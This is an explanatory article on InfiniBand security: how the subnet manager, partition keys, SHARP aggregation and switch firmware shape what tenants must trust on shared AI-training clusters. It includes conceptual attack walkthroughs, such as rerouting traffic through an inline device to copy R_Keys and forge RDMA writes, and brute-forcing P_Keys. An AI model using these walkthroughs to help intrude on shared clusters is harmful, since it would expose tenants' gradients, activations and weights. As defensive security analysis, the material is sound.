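# Trust in InfiniBand networks: the subnet manager, partition keys and switch firmware

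## What is an InfiniBand fabric, and whom must its users trust?

InfiniBand is a networking standard for joining many servers into one large computer. Supercomputer centres have used it since the early 2000s, and AI companies now use it to link the servers that train their models. The newest links carry 800 gigabits per second, and each switch adds about 500 nanoseconds of delay, according to Oracle, a cloud provider that rents out InfiniBand clusters. Most of the hardware comes from NVIDIA, the AI chip maker, which agreed in 2019 to buy Mellanox, the last independent supplier.

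The switches, adapters and links of one InfiniBand network form a fabric. A single program, the subnet manager, discovers every device on the fabric and gives it an address, a set of routes and a list of the groups it may communicate with. On many other networks, machines work out addresses and routes among themselves. A company that rents servers on a shared InfiniBand fabric therefore depends on the subnet manager, the software inside the switches, and the people who run both.

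### The parts and their jobs

A server joins the fabric through a host channel adapter (HCA), the InfiniBand counterpart of a network card. Unlike an ordinary card, the adapter carries out remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one host's adapter reads or writes another host's memory without involving the other host's processor. As Oracle points out, this can be a server's main memory or a GPU's memory, so data can move between GPUs in different servers with very little work for either operating system.

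Switches connect the adapters. Each switch holds a forwarding table, which maps a destination address to an output port. The subnet manager, not the switch, computes this table and writes it to the switch.

The subnet manager (SM) is ordinary software that can run on a server or inside a switch. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* gives a limit of 2,048 nodes for one version that runs on a switch. Every switch and adapter runs a small counterpart, the subnet management agent, which replies to the manager's queries, applies its settings and sends it a notice (a "trap") when something changes, such as a link going down.

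Only one manager, the master, may be in charge at a time. Others can wait as standbys, which poll the master at intervals to check whether it has failed, as O'Reilly's *Introduction to the SM States* explains. When two managers discover each other, the one with the higher priority setting becomes master. If the settings are equal, according to NVIDIA, the one with the lower GUID does. A GUID is a 64-bit identifier, stored in a device's flash memory, that the manager uses to identify a device or port. The manager gets the GUID by querying the device, so at first it has no other evidence of the device's identity.

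Managers and agents communicate in management datagrams (MADs), a standard message format. The subnet manager configures devices with a kind of MAD called the subnet management packet (SMP). Hal Rosenstock, who then maintained an open-source subnet manager, wrote in a slide deck for users that SMPs always use queue pair 0 and virtual lane 15 (*Subnet Management (SM) and Subnet Adminstration (SA) in OpenFabrics*, 2013). A queue pair is the pair of send and receive queues at one end of a conversation, and a virtual lane is a separately buffered share of a link. Data packets never use lane 15, so congestion in ordinary traffic does not delay the manager. SMPs are also exempt from the partition checks that apply to all other packets.

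Hosts also send queries, mainly about how to reach another host, and the subnet administrator (SA) answers them. Rosenstock treats the SA as part of the subnet manager, in effect the same program replying in ordinary packets.

NVIDIA sells these functions together as the Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which combines a subnet manager with monitoring and an administrator's interface. According to NVIDIA's *Main Functionality Modules*, one person can use that interface to assign ports to partitions, choose the routing algorithm, watch traffic, upgrade firmware, and restart switches and hosts. A second UFM server can stand by to take over if the active one fails.

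NVIDIA's *UFM Communication Requirements* describes two connections that UFM needs. One runs into the fabric and carries MADs to switches and adapters. The other runs to the out-of-band management network, an Ethernet network separate from the fabric. Administrators use this network to reach UFM's web interface, and UFM uses it to reach the switches' management software. The two UFM servers also use it to stay synchronized.

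The out-of-band network connects much more than UFM. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a reference design for clusters of DGX B300 servers in which this network connects the management ports of every server, switch, storage device and power unit. Those ports include the ones on the servers' baseboard management controllers, small computers that can control a server even while its main processor is off. "Out-of-band" here means off the InfiniBand fabric, but not necessarily on separate hardware, since the design runs its Ethernet management networks on shared physical equipment and separates them logically.

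### From power-on to the first data packet

A fabric that has just powered on cannot carry data because, although the cables work, no port has an address and the switches' forwarding tables are empty. According to Misguided Engineering's *Fabric Initialization*, a set of personal study notes, a port in this state can send only subnet management packets (SMPs) and flow-control packets.

The source code of OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager that Rosenstock maintained, shows the next steps. Details may have changed, but the code is still a fair guide to current practice, since NVIDIA's *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes v5.27.1* (2026) describes the company's present manager as based on OpenSM.

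1. Discovery. The manager queries the device it runs on, then the device one hop away, and each reply opens the way to the devices beyond. With no addresses to use, it sends what O'Reilly's *Packet Routing During Discovery* calls directed-route SMPs, which carry their path with them as a list of port numbers. The replies give each device's type, its number of ports and its GUIDs.
2. A check for other managers. If the sweep turns up a master or a manager with a better claim, the newcomer goes into standby and configures nothing.
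3. Partition tables. The manager writes a list of partition keys (P_Keys) into each adapter. These are 16-bit values that name the groups to which a port belongs. It can write matching lists into the neighbouring switch ports, if the operator has turned on checking there.
4. Addresses. The manager gives itself a local identifier (LID), and then gives one to every other adapter port and switch. A LID is a 16-bit address that switches use to forward packets within the subnet. Temple University's *Subnet Manager* warns that LIDs do not persist through reboots. OpenSM can keep them stable all the same, because it saves to disk a list of which GUID received which LID.
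5. Forwarding tables. For each switch and each destination LID, the manager picks an output port. Its default method, as NVIDIA documents it, takes the port with the fewest hops to the destination and breaks ties in favour of the port with the fewest destinations so far.
6. Activation. The manager sets the links to "armed" and then to "active". If every setting has taken effect, it writes "SUBNET UP" in its log. If some have failed, it sweeps again.

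Afterwards, the manager runs light sweeps, querying the switches for changes in the state of their ports. A change triggers the full procedure again, so a fabric that was set up correctly in the morning can have different routes by the afternoon.

Host A can now set up a connection to write to host B's memory. Software on A queries the subnet administrator, which returns a path record containing the source and destination LIDs, the packet size and data rate that the path allows, and the P_Key to use. A and B then exchange connection-management datagrams, and each prepares a queue pair on its adapter. B also sends A an R_Key, a token that authorises remote access to a region of B's memory.

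A's adapter sends the first data packet, which carries B's LID, the P_Key, B's queue pair number, the R_Key and the memory address for the data. Each switch looks up the LID and forwards the packet. B's adapter checks the P_Key, the queue pair, the sequence number and the R_Key, and drops the packet if any of them is wrong. Otherwise it writes the data directly into memory.

None of these keys encrypts the data. NVIDIA describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that play no part in cryptographic operations. Every message carries two checksums, which catch accidental damage but don't protect against deliberate changes, because anyone can compute a valid checksum for altered data.

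### How Ethernet admits a host

On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, which also use RDMA, a host has no access to the cluster network until it authenticates through the 802.1X standard. The switch port then opens with the settings for that customer's cluster. The machines that decide whether to admit the host are on a separate network. InfiniBand has no equivalent authentication step. Its subnet manager is on the same fabric that it manages, and the specification requires it to communicate with every adapter, including those in servers that tenants fully control. Oracle traces this to InfiniBand's origins in centres that had many users but a single trusted administration. InfiniBand does have an advantage in how it forwards packets. An Ethernet switch that does not know a destination may copy the packet to several ports, whereas an InfiniBand switch, as NVIDIA notes, forwards by the LIDs that the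 subnet manager assigned.

### What AI training puts on the links

A large model does not fit on one GPU, and training it on one would take far too long, so developers divide the work among thousands of GPUs. How they divide it determines what data crosses the network.

In the simplest arrangement, many copies of the model process different training examples at the same time. Each copy uses its own examples to compute gradients, which are adjustments to the model's weights, and the GPUs add these together at every step. Gradients derive from the training data, and researchers have reconstructed training examples from them under favourable conditions. When developers instead place successive layers of a model on different servers, the links carry activations, the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. Activations encode whatever the model is processing, including users' prompts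 once the model is in service.

Sharded weights are probably the most valuable of the three. To save memory, each GPU may store only a slice of the model and fetch the other slices from its peers shortly before using them. Most or all of the model can then cross the network during one training step, and an eavesdropper in the right place could collect it without breaking into any server.

Some of this traffic never reaches InfiniBand. Oracle distinguishes three networks in its GPU clusters: a front-end network to storage and the internet, a cluster network between hosts, and a faster interconnect, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, among the accelerators in one host or a few neighbouring ones. InfiniBand serves as the cluster network. How much sensitive data it carries depends on how the developers lay out the job, but a job that spans many racks must send at least some of its gradients, activations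 or weights over it.

InfiniBand shares this market with Ethernet in 2026. Oracle built its first large GPU clusters on Ethernet and added InfiniBand for NVIDIA's GB200 systems. NVIDIA's design for DGX B300 servers connects 576 eight-GPU servers, or 4,608 GPUs, through one InfiniBand compute fabric. The same design can use either InfiniBand or Ethernet for storage.

### The parties, and what they can harm

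A tenant is a customer who rents servers on the fabric, often with root access, which gives full control of the operating system. Root access also gives a tenant considerable control over the server's adapter, so tenants have reason to worry about one another. Oracle prepares for the possibility that customers' hosts will send forged management traffic, assume false identities and flood the subnet manager with requests.

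The operator runs the fabric and its subnet manager, and so decides who belongs to which partition and what route every packet takes. The vendor, usually NVIDIA, writes the switch and adapter firmware that enforces those decisions, and often writes the subnet manager too. If that firmware has a flaw, an operator can configure everything correctly and still fail to protect its tenants.

An intruder who gets into the management network, perhaps with a stolen password, gains much of the operator's power but has no contracts or reputation to protect. This access can extend beyond the network to the hosts. According to NVIDIA, when an operator uses UFM's optional host management, the UFM server logs in to hosts as root with credentials that it keeps in its own database.

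Any of these parties may threaten the confidentiality or integrity of a tenant's data, or the availability of the fabric. Confidentiality means that nobody outside the tenant's own group of servers can read the data. Integrity means that data arrives unaltered and from the host that appears to have sent it. A breach of integrity could be hard to notice in training, because a slightly wrong gradient changes the model slightly without crashing anything. Availability means that the fabric keeps working. Training is unusually sensitive to network failures because the GPUs in a job wait for one another at every step, so one bad link can stall thousands of them.

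A tenant with root access can inspect its own servers and much of its own adapters. It can learn far less about the fabric beyond the first cable, and much of that information comes from the subnet administrator, which is the operator's program, or from documents that the operator and the vendor publish. Even the path record that A received lists the two ends of a path but none of the switches between them. Which of these parties must a tenant trust because it cannot check them itself?

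## What can the subnet manager see, and what can it redirect?

Suppose a dishonest operator, employee or intruder controls the subnet manager, but everything else works as designed. The tenant's servers are sound, and the switches and adapters apply the manager's settings correctly. The tenant's data does not normally pass through the manager, so whoever controls it cannot immediately read that data. They can see who is using the fabric and when, and they can choose the path the data takes.

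### What the manager learns in the course of its work

To run a fabric, the subnet manager must discover and map every device and link in it. It also writes the partition tables, so it has a record of which servers belong together. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, a guide to setting up clusters for several tenants, includes a sample listing of one partition that shows each port's GUID, LID, link state and host name. One of the host names identifies a storage server.

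Hosts reveal more whenever they query the subnet administrator. A request for a path to host B suggests that the sender is about to contact B. Hosts also register services there and ask to join multicast groups. Path requests don't reveal every connection, though. *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a study of attacks on RDMA storage, describes how a program can set up a connection manually without querying the subnet administrator, using parameters it received some other way, such as over an ordinary TCP connection.

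Port counters fill many of those gaps. A performance manager polls every device for statistics, which NVIDIA says can come from the device's hardware, firmware or software. According to NVIDIA, an administrator can use UFM's programming interface to get a map of traffic and congestion across the fabric, or to get the counters for one job by giving the names of its hosts. NVIDIA's list of port events describes other counters that show how long a port had data waiting to go out and how much bandwidth it lost to congestion. According to its release notes, firmware for NVIDIA's Quantum-2 switches has since added histograms of packet sizes and of data received, and a reading of how much data is queuing at each output.

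These counters can reveal details of a training job even though they contain no gradients or prompts. GPUs in training exchange data in bursts at every step, so someone who read the counters often enough could probably work out how long a step takes and how many servers the job uses, and could see when the job stops after a fault. A tenant training an unannounced model might not want a competitor to know that.

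### Packet mirroring

The manager's server is at the edge of the fabric like any other host, and packets from host A to host B do not pass through it. To read them, the manager must either change their route or have a device copy them.

NVIDIA documents a way to copy some packets to UFM. The Quantum-2 release notes list support for "mirroring of congested packets towards UFM". According to an earlier NVIDIA manual, a UFM plugin sets up mirroring on switches and adapters and then captures the mirrored packets. NVIDIA says the plugin's current version has five triggers. Three concern faults: failed routes, fast recovery from bad links, and physical errors. A fourth concerns completion queue entries, the records that an adapter writes when it finishes a request. The fifth, congestion, matters most here because the packets waiting in a congested queue are usually tenants' own data.

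When a packet enters a switch, the switch stores it in a buffer at the input port and puts a pointer to it in the output port's queue. The switch reports congestion if the amount of data in that queue exceeds a threshold, which the administrator sets between 1% and 1,023% of the size of an input port. The threshold can exceed 100% because one output queue can point to data from several inputs. The administrator also chooses what percentage of congested packets to mirror, and whether to mirror them across the whole network or only for listed GUIDs, which could confine the mirroring to devices that serve one tenant. The plugin archives the resulting events in files and can stream them to other systems.

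NVIDIA does not specify, in the release notes or either manual, whether the copies include the payload. They plausibly contain only the headers, since those are enough to diagnose congestion and shorter copies would put less load on the fabric, but a tenant cannot count on this. Even a copy without the payload could disclose the R_Key for B's memory, because the first packet of an RDMA write usually carries the key within its first 36 bytes.

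In *How to configure Port mirroring on MQM9700 Switch*, forum user pbayyareddy asked how to copy everything that enters one port of a Quantum-2 switch to another port. NVIDIA's support staff replied that InfiniBand switches cannot mirror ports, by design and under the InfiniBand specification. Their reply is consistent with congestion mirroring if they meant a complete copy of a port's traffic, because congestion mirroring copies only packets that meet its trigger. On a busy port with a low threshold and a high mirroring percentage, it might copy nearly all the traffic, though the collector's link would still limit how much it could receive.

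### Redirecting traffic: a worked example

The manager gains much more from rerouting than from mirroring, and rerouting needs no special feature. For example, a fabric might have two leaf switches, which connect to hosts, and two spine switches, which connect the leaves. Host A is on Leaf 1 and has LID 11. Host B is on Leaf 2 and has LID 12. Each switch has a forwarding-table entry for B's LID, and the manager changes just one of these entries.

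| Switch | Output port for LID 12, before | Output port for LID 12, after |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | 31, to Spine 1 | 32, to Spine 2 |
| Spine 1 | 2, to Leaf 2 | 2, to Leaf 2 |
| Spine 2 | 2, to Leaf 2 | 2, to Leaf 2 |
| Leaf 2 | 1, to B | 1, to B |

Packets to B from A and every other host on Leaf 1 now cross Spine 2. B's replies still cross Spine 1, because they are addressed to A's LID and the manager has not changed the forwarding entries for that LID.

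The change of route has so far done no harm. Subnet managers routinely change routes to balance load or avoid a dead link. Quantum-2 switches also support adaptive routing, in which the switch itself chooses among several permitted ports according to their load. So even if A somehow detected that its packets were taking a different route, that would not show that anything was wrong.

Now the operator adds a device, X, with one cable to port 30 of Spine 2 and another to port 30 of Leaf 2. The manager changes Spine 2's entry for LID 12 from port 2 to port 30. Packets then travel from A through Leaf 1, Spine 2, X and Leaf 2 to B. X needs the second cable because Spine 2's new entry would send any packet returned to Spine 2 straight back to X. X must also accept packets not addressed to it, which an ordinary adapter discards, so it would probably be a board with a programmable chip. X can read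 and change everything that passes through it.

| Packet field | After the move to Spine 2 | After X alters the payload |
|---|---|---|
| Source and destination LIDs | Same | Same |
| P_Key, B's queue pair number, sequence number | Same | Same |
| Memory address and R_Key | Same | Same |
| Payload | Same | Different |
| End-to-end checksum | Same | New value, also valid |
| Link checksum | New value on each link, as usual | New value on each link, as usual |
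| Virtual lane and congestion mark | May change, as usual | May change, as usual |

No field lists the switches that a packet has passed through, and B's adapter makes its usual checks whichever route the packet took. It also verifies the checksums and, as Taranov and colleagues describe, that the packet's routing information matches an open connection, but the altered packet passes all of these checks.

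The checksums fail to expose X because they don't depend on a secret. *rxe icrc* (Mellanox Technologies and System Fabric Works, 2016), a file of Linux kernel code for RDMA over Ethernet, computes the end-to-end checksum with the standard CRC-32 function, whose inputs are the data, its length and a running value. Fast hardware can do the same calculation as packets leave. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source design for a programmable network card that computes and inserts this checksum at 100 gigabits per second. That card is for Ethernet, and X would need to be several times faster to keep up with a current InfiniBand link.

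A checksum made with a secret key would let B detect the altered payload. B still couldn't use it to tell whether a packet had passed through X, because the checksum would remain valid if X copied the packet and forwarded it unchanged. The hosts' only other clue is the delay that X adds, but ordinary congestion adds delay too.

The operator's own tools could reveal the detour to someone with access to them. The diagnostic program described in NVIDIA's *ibdiagnet InfiniBand Fabric Diagnostic Tool User Manual v2.21* dumps the configuration of every switch and checks that routes are correct and free of deadlock-prone loops. A route through X that delivers its packets might well pass that check. Comparing the dump with the cabling plan would give a better chance of finding X, but the engineer who did this would work for the operator.

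*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) concluded that InfiniBand's protections are insufficient to keep data secret or intact against an attacker inside the network. An attacker who alters packets can do more than corrupt a gradient. In a paper on sRDMA, a proposed encrypted form of RDMA, Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues pointed out that if hosts move program code over RDMA, the attacker can plant code on the receiving machine.

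Some published defences do not cover a dishonest subnet manager. *Bedrock*, by Xing, Hsu and colleagues, uses programmable Ethernet switches to catch forged RDMA packets by checking whether they come from the right place in the network's topology. It assumes that an attacker cannot change the topology, and it explicitly leaves a malicious network out of scope. That is reasonable against a rogue tenant, but a dishonest manager controls the topology that Bedrock relies on.

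### Partitions, multicast and slow links

The manager can also write a tenant's P_Key into the partition table of any port. That port can then send packets that pass the partition check at B, and so try to reach B's software. It does not start receiving the tenant's traffic, because switches still forward each packet by its LID.

Switches do copy multicast packets. On Ethernet, a host can often receive multicast traffic just by listening. On InfiniBand, as NVIDIA points out, a host must request to join a group, and the switches' tables change only after the subnet manager approves. A malicious manager could add a port of its own without a request, and the switches would then send that port every packet for the group. This would expose relatively little of a training job, because most of the job's data goes from one adapter to one other. Switches don't duplicate those packets, because they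 look up multicast addresses in a separate table. Address lookups and announcements to many hosts are at greater risk.

The manager can easily cut a tenant off by disabling B's link or removing B from its partition. It can also slow a tenant down, which is harder to notice because no link fails. Suppose host C is beside A on Leaf 1, host D is beside B on Leaf 2, and every link carries 400 gigabits per second. If A sends to B through Spine 1 while C sends to D through Spine 2, both flows can use the full rate. If the manager puts both flows on Spine 1, they share one link and get about 200 gigabits per second each, which can hold up the whole training job.

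Other settings can have a similar effect. The sample listing in NVIDIA's runbook shows a packet size, a rate limit and a service level (a class of priority) for each partition. The subnet administrator can also return a path record with a needlessly low data rate, though hosts that set up connections by hand would not see it. Taranov and colleagues slowed victims down from outside by forging the congestion notices that tell an adapter to send less. A manager has less need to forge notices because it holds the key to the devices' congestion-control settings and can change those settings directly.

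A tenant would see only a slow network, and would have to ask the operator for the UFM counters that would help explain it.

### SHARP: gradients that the switches add up

All of this assumes that the switches only deliver packets. With NVIDIA's Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP), they also do arithmetic. Without SHARP, servers that train copies of a model exchange their gradients and add them up themselves. With SHARP, the switches form a tree, and each switch adds up the values it receives from below and sends the total up. The switch at the top completes the sum and sends it back down.

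Suppose the gradients for one weight in the model are 0.2 on host A, 0.4 on C, −0.1 on B and 0.3 on D. Leaf 1 adds the gradients from A and C and sends 0.6 to the spine. Leaf 2 adds those from B and D and sends 0.2. The spine adds the two sums and returns 0.8 to all four hosts. Each leaf sends the spine one number instead of two, and the reduction in traffic is much larger with dozens of hosts on each leaf.

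To do this, a switch must read every value and replace it with a different one. No host computed the 0.8 that reaches A, and an end-to-end checksum cannot protect it because the data has to change on the way. If a faulty or malicious spine returned 0.9, the hosts could detect this only by repeating the addition among themselves, which would cancel the benefit. Ordinary encryption between the hosts would not solve the problem, because a switch cannot add values that it cannot read. A tenant that uses SHARP therefore trusts the switches with the contents of its traffic as well as its delivery.

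A program called the aggregation manager sets up the trees and configures which jobs the switches serve. It is separate from the subnet manager, but NVIDIA requires it to run inside UFM for SHARP to respect partitions, so one administrator probably controls both. In principle, that administrator could add their own participant to a tenant's tree. That participant would receive the sums and could change them through its own contribution.

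SHARP uses two kinds of key. The first, the AM_Key, is a 64-bit secret that the cloud administrator chooses and the aggregation manager writes into every switch. The switches then accept configuration messages only if they contain this key. NVIDIA warns that without this protection, a tenant's program could impersonate the aggregation manager. The second is a job key, which the aggregation manager generates for each job and gives to the SHARP software on the tenant's hosts, so that one tenant cannot send messages on behalf of another.

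If a message contains the wrong key, the switch drops it silently and sends the aggregation manager a notice, trap number 257. NVIDIA advises administrators to watch for these traps, since a large number may mean that a tenant is trying to guess the key. At a million tries per second, guessing a random key would take almost 300,000 years on average. Theft is a more realistic worry, because the AM_Key, like other InfiniBand keys, travels inside the messages it authorises. Anyone who can read those messages on a link can copy it, and NVIDIA lists it as a single key for the whole subnet. Replacing it regularly would limit the damage. The Quantum-2 release notes include it among the keys the firmware can update periodically, but NVIDIA's security overview restricts periodic updates to keys set for each port.

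Partitions add some separation. With partition support on, a host can start a SHARP job only if it belongs to a defined partition, and the administrator can bar a partition from using SHARP. By default, each adapter serves one SHARP job at a time, and each job needs at least two adapters. These limits stop one tenant from taking up everyone's share. If an adapter is a full member of several partitions, SHARP picks one arbitrarily and logs a warning, though NVIDIA considers this rare in clouds. NVIDIA also lists an optional Q_Key on the compute nodes among SHARP's new features. A receiver checks this value before it accepts certain kinds of packet.

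These measures protect tenants from one another but not from the administrator, whose program hands out the keys. A tenant that distrusts the administrator or the switches can add its gradients on its own GPUs instead of using SHARP, but this is slower, and the gradients still cross the switches unencrypted.

### How much do memory keys limit the manager?

The manager cannot directly access a host's memory. When a program on B registers a region of memory for remote access, B's adapter creates an R_Key without involving the manager. The adapter checks this key and, according to Xing and colleagues, also refuses any request for an address outside the region, without telling the application. NVIDIA builds the key check into the adapter's silicon and says that even an attacker with root access to the host cannot turn it off. A protection domain narrows access further by tying R_Keys to particular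 queue pairs.

This would be a strong limit if the keys stayed secret. An R_Key has only 32 bits, and any endpoint that has it can use it, as Taranov noted in a talk on *sRDMA* (2021). Some adapters have also produced keys that are easy to guess. Tsai and Zhang (2019), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, registered 5,000 memory regions on each of three generations of Mellanox adapters, ConnectX-3 to ConnectX-5, and found clear patterns in the keys. The first 500 went up in sequence. Those adapters are old, and newer ones may produce keys that are harder to guess.

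An RDMA packet carries its R_Key unencrypted, next to the memory address, so device X can copy both from A's ordinary traffic instead of guessing. An attack could then run as follows.

1. The manager routes the traffic through X in both directions, from A to B and from B to A.
2. A writes to B's memory. X reads B's queue pair number, the sequence number, the R_Key and the address.
3. X builds a packet of its own with A's LID as the source, the next sequence number, the same R_Key and a different address in the same region. It adds valid checksums.
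4. B's adapter makes its checks, finds nothing wrong and writes X's data into memory.
5. A's next genuine packet has the sequence number that X has just used, so X renumbers A's later packets, and B's acknowledgements, to keep the connection alive.

X can also send a read request if B has allowed remote reads of that region. B's adapter addresses the response to A, and X intercepts it on the link.

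Taranov and colleagues carried out the central step, the forgery, from a different position, using an unprivileged program on the same server as one end of the victim's connection. The program created a second connection to the same destination, and the adapter there could not tell the two apart because RDMA packets do not include the sender's queue pair number. This worked on both native InfiniBand and Ethernet. The researchers had to guess the sequence number and other values, which X can read from the link. The version with X is an inference from their result and the packet format. It would take some engineering, but it needs no further flaw in the adapters.

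Applications can make a stolen key less useful with memory windows, which can tie access to a single queue pair. This stops a thief on another connection, but not X, which uses A's own connection. Xing and colleagues also found that none of the 13 public RDMA systems they studied used memory windows.

Even then, X can access only the memory that programs on B have registered, and only in the ways they have allowed. It can't reach the operating system's memory or other programs' private memory unless someone has registered that too. In AI training, however, the registered memory holds the gradients, activations and weights, which are what the tenant most wants to protect. The R_Key stops a manager who can only send management packets, but it gives almost no protection against one who can also put a device like X on the path.

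## How do partition keys separate tenants, and when do they fail?

An operator that runs its subnet manager honestly must still keep its tenants apart, and on InfiniBand it does this mainly with partitions. A partition is a group of ports that may exchange packets, much like a virtual LAN on Ethernet. The receiving adapter checks each packet's partition key (P_Key) with a simple test in hardware. The failures auditors have found in rented clusters came from wrong entries in the P_Key tables or from other settings that people easily confuse with partitions.

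### Sixteen bits and one rule

A P_Key has 16 bits. The lower 15 name the partition, and the top bit gives the port's membership in it, with 1 for full and 0 for limited. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, two keys match only if their lower 15 bits are the same and at least one has the top bit set. Full members can therefore communicate with every member of the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. In hexadecimal, setting the top bit adds 0x8000, so a full member of partition 0x0010 has the key 0x8010 and a limited member has 0x0010.

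Limited membership suits a shared service. If a storage server is a full member and its clients are limited members, each client can reach the server but not the other clients.

Every fabric also has a default partition, which lets hosts and management programs communicate. The lower 15 bits of its key are all 1, so the key is 0xFFFF for a full member and 0x7FFF for a limited one.

NVIDIA illustrates the rule with four ports in two partitions. With numbers filled in, their tables could look like this:

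| Port | Partition 0x0010 | Partition 0x0020 | Default partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port 1 | 0x8010 (full) | None | 0x7FFF (limited) |
| Port 2 | 0x0010 (limited) | None | 0x7FFF (limited) |
| Port 3 | 0x0010 (limited) | 0x8020 (full) | 0x7FFF (limited) |
| Port 4 | None | 0x8020 (full) | 0x7FFF (limited) |
| Subnet manager | None | None | 0xFFFF (full) |

The rule then settles every pair:

| Pair | May they talk? | Why |
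|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Yes | Both are in 0x0010, and port 1 is a full member |
| 1 and 3 | Yes | Both are in 0x0010, and port 1 is a full member |
| 2 and 3 | No | Both are in 0x0010, but only as limited members |
| 3 and 4 | Yes | Both are full members of 0x0020 |
| 1 and 4 | No | They share only the default partition, as limited members |
| 2 and 4 | No | They share only the default partition, as limited members |
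| Any port and the manager | Yes | The manager is a full member of the default partition |

Port 3 belongs to both partitions. Port 1 can reach port 3, and port 3 can reach port 4, but the fabric will not carry a packet from port 1 to port 4. Software on port 3's server could still copy data between the partitions, so both groups have to trust whoever controls that server.

### The default partition is the usual hole

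All three refusals in that example depend on the last column. If the four ports were full members of the default partition, each would hold 0xFFFF, and every pair could exchange packets through that partition, whatever other keys they held.

UFM, NVIDIA's management product, initially adds every adapter port to the default partition as a full member, according to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*. OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager, makes every port a full member of the default partition if it cannot find or read its partition file. If the file exists but has no rule for the default partition, OpenSM makes every port except its own a limited member.

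Full membership by default makes sense for a fabric with one owner, because everything works as soon as someone plugs it in. On a shared fabric, it defeats the separation the tenants' own partitions are meant to provide. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore advise operators to give each tenant its own P_Key and to make all hosts limited members of the default partition, which takes one line in UFM's configuration file. The UFM servers, switches, routers and gateways stay full members, so a tenant's host can still exchange packets with them through the default partition.

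An operator cannot simply remove the default partition. OpenSM creates it whatever the partition file contains, and hosts need it to query the subnet administrator.

### From a list of GUIDs to the tables

The administrator's list identifies ports by GUID. For example, one of NVIDIA's sample entries makes the port with GUID 0x8f10001072a41 a full member of partition 0x4.

1. The administrator enters the GUID, the partition number and the type of membership in UFM, through its web page or its programming interface. UFM writes them to the subnet manager's partition file.
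2. The subnet manager looks up the GUID in its map of the fabric, which shows the adapter port that reported this GUID and the switch port at the other end of the cable.
3. It sends the adapter a subnet management packet (SMP) that writes 0x8004 into the port's P_Key table. The extra 0x8000 is the full-membership bit.
4. If switch enforcement is on, it also writes the key into the table of the neighbouring switch port.
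5. When a program on the host opens a connection, it chooses a position in the adapter's table. The adapter reads the key at that position and puts it into each packet.

As NVIDIA points out, a program cannot use a partition that is missing from its port's table, because it never supplies the key itself. But it can choose any entry in the table, including the one for the default partition.

The GUIDs in the subnet manager's map come from the adapters themselves, so an adapter that reports another server's GUID could receive that server's partition memberships, unless the operator has another way to check which device is on which cable.

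### Why the switch has to check as well

The receiving adapter compares the partition key in the packet with the keys in its own table. It cannot verify that the sender was entitled to use that key.

P_Keys are easy to guess because there are only 32,767 valid partition numbers. At a million packets per second, an attacker could try all of them in about 33 milliseconds. Suppose the tenant on port 1 has root access to its server and has found a way to make its adapter send keys of its choice, perhaps by altering the firmware or writing to the adapter's P_Key table. To reach port 4, the tenant sends it a packet with the key 0x8020. Port 4's adapter accepts the packet because 0x8020 is in its table.

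The switch next to the attacker can prevent this because it is outside the tenant's server. Its table for port 1 contains only 0x8010 and 0x7FFF, so it drops the packet with 0x8020 before it enters the fabric. To get past this check, the attacker would have to change the switch as well.

The InfiniBand specification requires adapters to check P_Keys but makes the check optional in switches. In OpenSM, an administrator can apply the switch check to packets entering the switch, packets leaving it, both, or neither. The check on entering packets is the one that stops a forger. The OpenSM configuration file in AlmaLinux, a Linux distribution, turns on both checks, and so does UFM, according to NVIDIA's *UFM Subnet Manager Default Properties*, so operators who keep these defaults have this protection.

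The check also limits an older problem, floods of packets with random P_Keys, which *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture* (Lee, Kim and Yousif) simulated in 2005. The victims' adapters dropped the packets, but only after they had crossed the network and used capacity that other hosts needed. The simulated fabric had 16 hosts in four random partitions, with links of 2.5 gigabits per second. Without an attacker, a high-priority packet waited about 5 microseconds on average before it could enter the network. One attacker sending at full speed added as much as 50 microseconds. With several attackers, the average wait rose to as much as 100 microseconds, and low-priority traffic fared worse.

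Lee and colleagues proposed filtering these packets at the switch next to the sender. That switch port needs only the keys of the one host attached to it, whereas filtering everywhere would require every switch to store every host's keys. They also suggested reducing the work by turning the filter on only after a victim's adapter had reported a wrong key. UFM's default setting in effect keeps the filter always on, so the first switch should now stop a flood of packets with random keys. The delays they measured are a poor guide to today's links, which are hundreds of times faster.

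A P_Key controls which nodes may communicate but doesn't limit how much they send. A tenant can therefore flood the network with packets that carry a valid key between its own servers, and those packets may share links with another tenant's traffic.

SMPs are exempt from the P_Key checks in both the adapter and the switch, because a port that has just started up has no useful P_Key table yet and the subnet manager must reach it to write one. But the same exemption lets an SMP from a tenant's server cross partition boundaries, unless something else stops it. SMPs can also change the P_Key tables. A device can protect its table by requiring a separate secret, the management key (M_Key), before it accepts new settings. On a fabric without M_Keys, a tenant with root access might be able to rewrite both its adapter's table and the switch's.

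### No cipher and no secret

NVIDIA's publications are inconsistent about what partitions provide. Its security guide describes InfiniBand keys as access tokens that are not used in cryptographic operations. But its June 2026 post about new security settings for UFM described tenants on a shared fabric as "cryptographically and logically separated at the hardware level". An earlier NVIDIA post listed "encrypted key exchanges" among InfiniBand's features.

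The guide is the better authority here because it explains the packet format and the checks step by step. The June post names no cipher, and the closest it comes to cryptography is its mention of random seeds for generating management keys. Random keys are harder to guess, but they don't encrypt anything. P_Keys aren't even random, because an administrator or a program assigns them from a range. "Logically separated" fairly describes a well-configured fabric, but a customer who took "cryptographically" literally might wrongly conclude that nobody on the path could read its data.

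In 2005, Lee and colleagues objected that InfiniBand authenticates a packet only by checking that it carries the right key in plain text. They proposed filling the packet's checksum field with a 32-bit tag computed from a secret, which would have cut the chance of a successful forgery to about one in a billion without changing the packet format. NVIDIA's guide still describes ordinary checksums.

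Partitions separate ports, so they can't isolate programs that share a port. NeVerMore (Taranov et al., 2022) demonstrated a packet injection attack that partitions could not have stopped, because the attacker's program and the victim's shared one adapter and so used the same P_Key table. The attack worked even when IPsec, a standard way of encrypting network traffic, protected the link between machines, because the attacker's packets went through the same encrypted channel as the victim's.

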